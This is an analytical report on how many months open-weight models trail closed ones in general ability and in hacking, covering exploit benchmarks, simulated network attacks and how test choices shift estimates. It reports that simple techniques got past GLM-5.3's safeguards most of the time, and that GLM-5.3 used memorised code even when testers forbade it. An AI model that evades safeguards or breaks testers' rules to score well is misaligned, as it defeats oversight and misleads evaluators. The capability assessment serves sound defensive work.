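
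All these indexes describe a model with one number, which works reasonably well unless the model is much stronger in some areas than in others. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model immediately ranked first for website code in a comparison where people choose the better of two models' work. It scored 1,679 against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 got about 39%, while some closed models came close to 90%. How far behind K3 was in general therefore depends on how many tests of each kind the index includes.

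### Gaps in points and gaps in months

On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal gap, or how long open-weight models take to reach a level that closed models have already reached. The vertical gap is the difference in score between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same day. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above the best open-weight model.

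Dividing the gap in points by how fast closed models gain points gives a rough lag in months. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14.3. Eight points is just under four months of progress at Anthropic's speed and nearly seven at OpenAI's. The lag in months can therefore change with the speed of the closed models even if the gap in points stays the same.

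Whether the gap is measured in points or months also affects how large it seems. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, says in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models have caught up on capability and price. On 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. Yet the same publication estimates a lag of 4.4 months. Both figures can be right because closed models had gained only a few points on that index in those months.

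Working out when a dangerous ability becomes public requires the lag in months. The gap in points is more useful for judging how much better a defender's rented model is than an attacker's downloaded one.

### Looking back and looking forward

Raschka starts from an existing open-weight model and estimates how long ago closed models were that good. People who worry about misuse often want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it has happened.

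*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning coding, measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models have already reached. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. That gap can be dated to September 2024, as the time open models then took to catch up, or to January 2025, as how far behind they were by then. The analysis uses the later date because open-weight models have not yet matched some thresholds that closed models crossed recently. Leaving those thresholds out would make the most recent gaps look too short, since only the quick matches would be counted.

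The backward and forward views can give quite different lags. Looking backward, scaling01 calculated in July that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Looking forward, scaling01 extended the trend lines to the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. Moonshot's trend would reach that score after about 8.6 months, and the trend for all Chinese developers after about 11. The forward lags are longer because American models were improving faster on the index.

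On Epoch's index, scaling01 put Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview, and Raschka's figures show that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November. On that basis, K3.1 Pro would have roughly matched Mythos Preview about seven months after its announcement, somewhat sooner than forecast. But this comparison combines two indexes and should carry little weight until K3.1 Pro has an ECI score.

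### The estimates

Epoch AI has the longest record of estimating the lag. In 2024 it estimated about a year. In October 2025 it reported an average of 3.5 months for the period since January 2023, and its 2026 update gave four months for January to May. Epoch AI changed its method between these estimates, so they don't form a clean trend. The 2025 average also includes the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

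The average lag for 2026 was four months when Epoch counted statistical ties as catching up, and six when it required a strictly higher score. To identify ties, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the test scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that was probably worse could still pass. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, had an ECI of 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 and below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months before K2.6. But Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which was wide enough to include GPT-5.5's score.

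CAISI runs its own tests rather than relying on developers' scores. It found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model at its release in June. It rated the model level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

Mozilla based its 4.4-month estimate on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted one trend to closed models and another to open-weight ones, then measured the time between them. It estimated that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model manages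 12-hour tasks, an open-weight one should manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and METR had tested few of the newer open-weight models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that the latest Chinese model in METR's results dated from November 2025.

Several others have estimated the lag using the Artificial Analysis indexes or their own tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), applied one version of the Intelligence Index to every model back to 2023 and measured the lag of each open-weight model that set a new record. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, ran models from each period on tests typical of that period. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models up to October 2025 and took its range for the lag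 from other people's data.

| Source | Time of estimate | Open-weight model | Scale or tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available, 2023–2025 | ECI | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| UK AISI | Models to October 2025 | Best available | External data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available, January–May | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
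| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Each new record | 9 public tests; 8 private tests | 4–6 months; 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 15 tests | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index; ECI | 1.5 months; 4.4–5.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | Four tests of AI agents | 4.8 months; 6 months |
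| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trend line | METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Raschka's figure is the newest. It concerns the strongest open-weight model and comes from a single index. On that index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

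### The choice of tests matters most

Three published estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with models released two months earlier. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months old, the smallest gap in his series. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. It had committed to a list of tests before seeing any results, and two of the nine it ran on V4 Pro were not public. The biggest differences appeared on those two and on a hacking test.

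The gap also varied by subject in an earlier evaluation, in which CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released by Moonshot that November. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 89.3% against GPT-5's 89.8%. On fixing real software bugs, it scored 56.2% against 66.7% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4. Knowledge tests alone would have shown almost no lag. Even a long list of tests can overrepresent some skills. Among the 35 tests that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, scaling01 counted 24 of vision or agent work, none of long documents and little serious mathematics.

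Estimates of when open-weight models caught up differ just as much for o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 matched it 130 days after o1-preview's release. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 fell short and that an updated R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open-weight models still hadn't caught up on WeirdML after 11 months.

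Developers can also tune their models to the tests, either by copying test questions into the training data or, more subtly, by training on practice tasks built to closely resemble a public test. The second method improves the score more than it improves general ability. Private tests are harder to tune for. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, which is the best evidence that such tuning shortens the measured lag, perhaps by nearly half. Epoch also warns that its own estimate is probably too short for this reason.

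But the private tests may overstate the lag. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed models have had more exposure to the ARC-AGI puzzles because testers have to send the questions to the developers' servers. If this inflated closed models' scores, they would appear to cross each threshold too early. The analysis also notes that the first model past a threshold is often one that got lucky, and since most tests include more closed models than open ones, that model is more likely to be closed. The true lag in general ability probably lies between the public and private results, but nobody has determined where.

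### How hard the testers try

Testers don't always try equally hard to get the best performance from open-weight and closed models. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best software for giving a model tools and breaking up its tasks raised the success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with a basic set-up. An advantage of that size could easily equal several months of progress.

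Tests can underrate an open-weight model if it is run incorrectly. Testers with private questions often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer. These companies sometimes make small errors in running the models, and the errors are hard to detect. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights to its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published scores. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

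The lag looks too short if open-weight models are tested at higher effort than closed ones. Moonshot ran all its published tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests, according to thezvi. Maximum effort is still a fair setting for estimating what a determined attacker could get out of the weights.

CAISI also had the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as request classifiers, switched off for its ability tests, which customers can't do. Otherwise, a closed model that refused a task would look incapable of it, and the measured lag would be too short specifically on tasks that resemble misuse.

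### Which dates count

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and made it available immediately through its own service. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that week, but the weights were not due until 27 July. Until then, K3 was a closed model for purposes of misuse. Measuring the lag to the announcement instead of the weight release makes it 11 days shorter, a large share of an estimate like scaling01's 1.5 months. Some developers take much longer to publish weights, or never do, so any count of "Chinese models" will mix open-weight models with closed ones. Alibaba's strongest models, for example, have often been closed.

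Publication and release dates can be further apart for closed models. Epoch's data list 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Counting from the publication date makes the lag nearly four months longer.

### The public frontier and the internal frontier

All the lags in the table are measured from the public frontier, which consists of closed models that people outside the company could use or at least read about. The internal frontier is normally ahead. It consists of the best models anywhere, including those that only a developer's own staff can use.

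The evidence on how far labs' internal models are ahead of their public ones is patchy. According to scaling01, Anthropic staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, on 9 June, about 15 weeks after staff got access to Mythos Preview. An earlier example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

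If Anthropic also had a model as strong as Fable 5.1 for 15 weeks before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 64 days to 169 days, or five and a half months, counted from when Anthropic first had the model. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's timetable for Fable 5.1 may have been quite different. But public figures clearly understate how long closed developers have had an ability before it becomes freely downloadable.

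Open-weight developers also keep models in-house before release, so the internal frontier may be a less useful measure of the race between companies. Moonshot, for example, probably had K3.1 Pro for some time before November. scaling01 suspects that American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the gap. For misuse, though, a model still counts as openly available from the day its weights are released.

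Epoch's figures leave out some closed models, because Epoch can include only models with enough public test results and companies hold some of their best models back for safety or commercial reasons. scaling01 argues that this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models finished or nearly finished. That was a guess at the time, but later releases made it look reasonable. Claude Fable 5.1 came out only five weeks after K3's weights.

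The internal frontier matters most for the research lead, because a developer can immediately use an unreleased model for safety research or to build defensive tools.

### Does an equal score mean equal use?

Some people took Kimi K3's scores to mean that the gap had closed. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag. It had outscored strong closed models that were only weeks old, and trailed only the two newest.

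Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI at work, disagreed with this reading. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he objected that people were judging K3 on "fairly saturated benchmarks" when they should have been trying it on very hard problems. He thought the model was good and roughly where he expected from the existing trend. thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six.

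Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he thinks closed models tend to be more robust and generally useful than open models with similar scores, because they have qualities that current tests don't capture. He also thinks Chinese companies focus slightly more on test scores than comparable American ones, because they need to keep appearing close to closed models to attract investors and users. He doesn't dispute that their models are strong, and he was surprised that the closed companies' advantage in computing power hadn't produced a wider gap.

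Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests they had chosen, yet SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute the preference to the better products Anthropic has built around its model, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and to public tests being an imperfect stand-in for real work. Only the second reason concerns the model. Someone who downloads weights has to build or borrow the surrounding software anyway, and good free versions exist, so a preference for Claude Code is weaker evidence of what an attacker can do than it might seem.

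Tests of professional work suggest a real but not enormous difference. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, where graders compare pieces of expert office work. On the usual scale for such rankings, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. K3's 48-point lead in website code means that people preferred its work about 57% of the time. The gap is wider on long documents. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%, according to Mozilla.

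Usage data gives some support to the view that open-weight models are not far behind. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. Their users are paying for work they find good enough. But OpenRouter carries only part of the market, and low prices explain some of these models' popularity.

Lambert expects closed models to dominate when users keep bringing new and varied problems, and open models to gain ground in repetitive, automated tasks. If he is right, the lag for misuse depends on the kind of misuse. Sending thousands of tailored phishing messages is repetitive, and a model that trails on hard problems may do it just as well as the leading model. A long attack on an unfamiliar network is closer to the varied work where he expects closed models to stay ahead. The lag in general ability is therefore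 only a rough first estimate of the lag for any particular misuse, and could be off by months in either direction.

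## How far behind are they in cyberattack?

In the summer of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by about four to seven months. The range is wide partly because an attack takes several skills. An attacker has to find a flaw in software, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control or steal data), and then often work through a network to reach something valuable. Open-weight models have nearly caught up at finding flaws, but they are some months behind at writing exploits and further behind at long attacks through a network.

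### AISI's measurements in July 2026

AISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight models it thought most likely to lead at hacking when they came out.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Of the rest, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 need an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

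GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This four-month lag was the same at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 computers and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's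 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 had not been among the strongest models at hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on this test.

AISI trusts the network result less because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it has lost track of a long plan.

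The lag was longer in 2025. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September that year were 6 to 10 months behind.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one run of Opus, which helps if success is partly luck but not if the attack includes a step the model can never do.

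AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underrated them. Its test networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. These conditions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. They should affect the measured lag less, since they apply to closed models too.

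CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agreed about GLM-5.2 and rated its hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. But both agencies compared it with models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead. On CAISI's set of 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. AISI said its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, and the results for the next two strong open-weight models differed.

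### Kimi K3 fell well short of the April jump

UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, before its weights were public. They tested the model on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw, only build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 markers of progress, starting with reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and ending with arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. A model's score is the share of markers it reaches.

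Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. On the network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5.

One of K3's ten runs completed all 32 steps. Four publicly released closed models had done this before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Still, the agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

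They called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot's model was hosted limited them to a few tests, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench.

### GLM-5.3 and exploit writing

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two weeks before it published the weights on 28 August. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more training on top. That was enough to more than double its ExploitBench score, according to the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*. Three testers have published ExploitBench scores for it:

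| Model | Z.ai | CAISI (Kimi K3 jointly with AISI) | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24.4% | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32.2% | 32% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4% | about 61% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 40.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.0% | – | – |

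The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Z.ai combined what GLM-5.3 achieved in three attempts at each flaw, CAISI counted the best of three, and the Japanese institute allowed only one. But in all three columns, GLM-5.3 scored far above every earlier open-weight model and above Opus 4.8. In the Japanese test, it achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, whose weights came out a month earlier, achieved none in the British and American test.

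The Japanese institute almost reached the opposite conclusion, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In its first run GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, far below its predecessor. The logs showed that the model had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. The testers changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52.1%. They changed three settings at once and don't know which one mattered. Earlier in October, when GLM-5.3 had already been downloadable for a month, the same institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

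The institute's full run on all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each, and took about 74 hours of computing.

The institute notes that ExploitBench runs V8 without the sandbox that a real browser puts around it, so taking control of V8 is only part of breaking into someone's computer. The institute also notes that the flaws are public, so the model may have seen analyses of them or even finished exploits in training.

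A test by Epoch AI removes some of these doubts. Browser makers often publish a security fix in their source code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits targeted a real browser rather than an isolated component, though the model still had the fix to guide it.

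The best closed models remain well ahead. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours. Opus 4.8 solved 120, Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

### GLM-5.3's safeguards

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

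Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and a finding that open rivals are dangerous helps it sell those models and argue for restricting Mythos Preview. The comparison also favours closed models, because a safeguarded Claude presumably includes the classifiers that Anthropic runs around the model, while GLM-5.3 has only the safeguards trained into its weights. A company hosting GLM-5.3 could add its own classifiers.

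Other testers support the main point, though. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its attack scenarios. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose but never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench. Whether a hacking request looks malicious depends mostly on its stated purpose, and a security professional and a criminal may ask for the same exploit.

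Because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, the bypass rates matter mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through someone else's service.

### Under five months or more than six?

Published estimates of GLM-5.3's lag appear to conflict. Fasano and colleagues liken its exploit writing to that of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, which implies a lag of 4.7 months. CAISI estimated about four months, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used Epoch's Cyber ECI, the hacking version of its capabilities index, and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

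Much of the difference probably comes from how one dates an open-weight model that scores between two closed ones. Suppose the best closed model scored 100 in February, a new one scored 150 on 7 April, and an open-weight model scored 140 in late August. Counting from the first closed model at least that good, which is April's, the lag is 4.7 months. Counting from the newest closed model it has overtaken, which is February's, the lag is more than six months. Neither method is wrong, and they agree more closely when the closed frontier advances in small, frequent steps. In spring 2026 it advanced in one large jump.

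GLM-5.3 seems to fit this example. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. GLM-5.2 had already matched February's closed models in AISI's and CAISI's tests. The gap from February to 28 August is 6.0 to 6.9 months, depending on the starting day, which is almost exactly Epoch's range.

The skills tested also contribute to the difference. An index averages several kinds of hacking test, while Anthropic concentrated on exploit writing, where Z.ai says GLM-5.3 improved most. A model can nearly match Mythos Preview at writing exploits and still be well behind it overall.

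The choice of end date may be a simpler explanation for most of the conflict. Epoch published its estimate on 16 October. If Lee and Barry counted back six to seven months from then, and not from GLM-5.3's release, they would have reached a date between mid-March and mid-April, a window that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview.

The ExploitBench scores that seem to support Anthropic's side of the comparison also call for some caution. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 61%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July, but GLM-5.3's figure keeps the best of three attempts. If CAISI's earlier score came from single attempts, it understates Mythos Preview, and the two models are further apart than they look. On Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was 24 points behind Fable 5, which scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch's general index. So "near Mythos Preview" is fair for exploit writing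 if "near" means somewhat below.

Even if one accepts the comparison with Mythos Preview, the lag depends on whose access to the closed model one counts from. Anthropic's staff first had a version 185 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Selected defenders got access in April through a programme called Project Glasswing. Other defenders had to wait for the public release of Fable 5, so they had 80 days to use such a model before they had to face one.

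### Finding flaws, writing exploits, running long attacks

The lag almost disappears when the task is to find flaws. CyberGym tests this with 1,507 tasks built on known vulnerabilities, and Z.ai reports scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Fable 5 is about 11 tasks, which is small enough to be chance, so the three were effectively tied. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the result as a win for GLM-5.3.

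GLM-5.2 had already done well in outside tests of the same skill. Semgrep, which makes software for finding flaws, tested how well AI systems find one common web flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, while two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%, so in that test the surrounding software made more difference than the choice between an open and a closed model.

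There is reason to discount the near-zero lag. CyberGym scores are bunched together, with GLM-5.2 at 77.2% and Opus 4.8 at 78.1%, but ExploitBench separates the same two models widely. CyberGym's easier tasks may no longer distinguish strong models.

The other reason is that models may remember the code they are tested on. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular's researchers examined, the model had used its memory to reconstruct the original code. In some runs this gave it an early clue, and in others it confirmed something the model had already found. GLM-5.3 repeatedly used remembered code even when the researchers explicitly forbade it. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so the effect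 on the lag is unclear. But scores on well-known code overstate how well any of these models would do on a company's private software.

A model can't have memorized flaws that nobody had reported. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that it found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old. Although these are Z.ai's own counts, they suggest that open-weight models can usefully search real code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders as much as attackers.

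Exploit writing is harder, and open-weight models lag further behind in it. GLM-5.3's results imply a lag of four to seven months, and the direct comparisons fit the lower half of that range better.

The gap is largest for long attacks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in many dependent stages, recovering when an approach fails. At the end of 2025, every model Irregular had publicly evaluated scored zero, according to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December. GLM-5.2 solved none, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one. Its weights came out in late July, seven to eight months after GPT-5.2.

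GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, set up alternative routes through the network and coordinated several machines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical. Irregular's FrontierCyber is an even harder test, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real targets. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 has a verified success on it.

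Irregular attributes the gap in long attacks more to reliability than to hacking knowledge. Suppose the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and independent of each other. A model that completed the whole path in one run out of ten would succeed at each step about 93% of the time, and one that completed it in seven runs out of ten would succeed about 99% of the time. The two models would look nearly identical on a test of single steps. Real steps differ a great deal in difficulty, so these figures are only an illustration, but they suggest why a four-month lag on narrow tasks could become seven months on a network. They also suggest that the lag could shrink quickly, since a small gain in reliability at each step would make a model much more likely to complete the whole path.

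These three lags may not hold for every test. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private evaluation of ten break-in scenarios, built from flaws its researchers had found themselves, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, released a few weeks before the article, did better than Opus 4.6. The test is small, but its questions were not public, so GLM-5.1's developers could not have tuned the model to them.

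### Size and direction of the lag

These are the main estimates, with the lags that follow from the comparisons above where the testers did not give one:

| Source | Open-weight model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | Open models generally | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
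| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All its hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Irregular | Kimi K3 | First solved long scenario | 7 to 8 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking in general | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Exploit writing | Somewhat under 5 months |
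| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

The estimate from Lyptus Research uses time horizons, like Mozilla's estimate for general ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons for hacking have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag is also 5.7 months, so an open-weight model should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. That increase is more than enough to offset the lag, so a patient attacker who lets an open-weight model use more tokens may outperform a casual user of a better closed one.

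The lag was shorter in 2026 than in 2025. AISI's two figures are the best evidence, because the same institute measured both. There is little sign that the lag kept shrinking. CAISI estimated about four months for both GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. Epoch's longer figure comes from a different method and can't show a trend by itself. At most, the evidence suggests that the lag fell in late 2025 or early 2026 and has stayed roughly level since.

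A constant lag still means that open-weight models are improving very fast, because closed models are. In June, GLM-5.2's best attempts on V8 fell well short of arbitrary code execution, but by the end of August a downloadable model could achieve it on several flaws. AISI was right to leave open whether the April jump would spread, since most of the jump in exploit writing did so in less than five months.

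As with general ability, the measured lag has errors in both directions. Weak elicitation lengthens it, and the Japanese test shows how large that error can be, while public tests with known answers probably shorten it. No outside test covers a model newer than GLM-5.3, though Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash have come out since.

Defenders deciding how quickly to patch should probably plan on a lag of about four months for exploits against a single program. An open-weight model that can reliably take over a whole network will take longer, perhaps arriving seven months or more after closed models can do the same, though that figure comes from networks with no active defenders.

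## How far behind are they in biology and chemistry?

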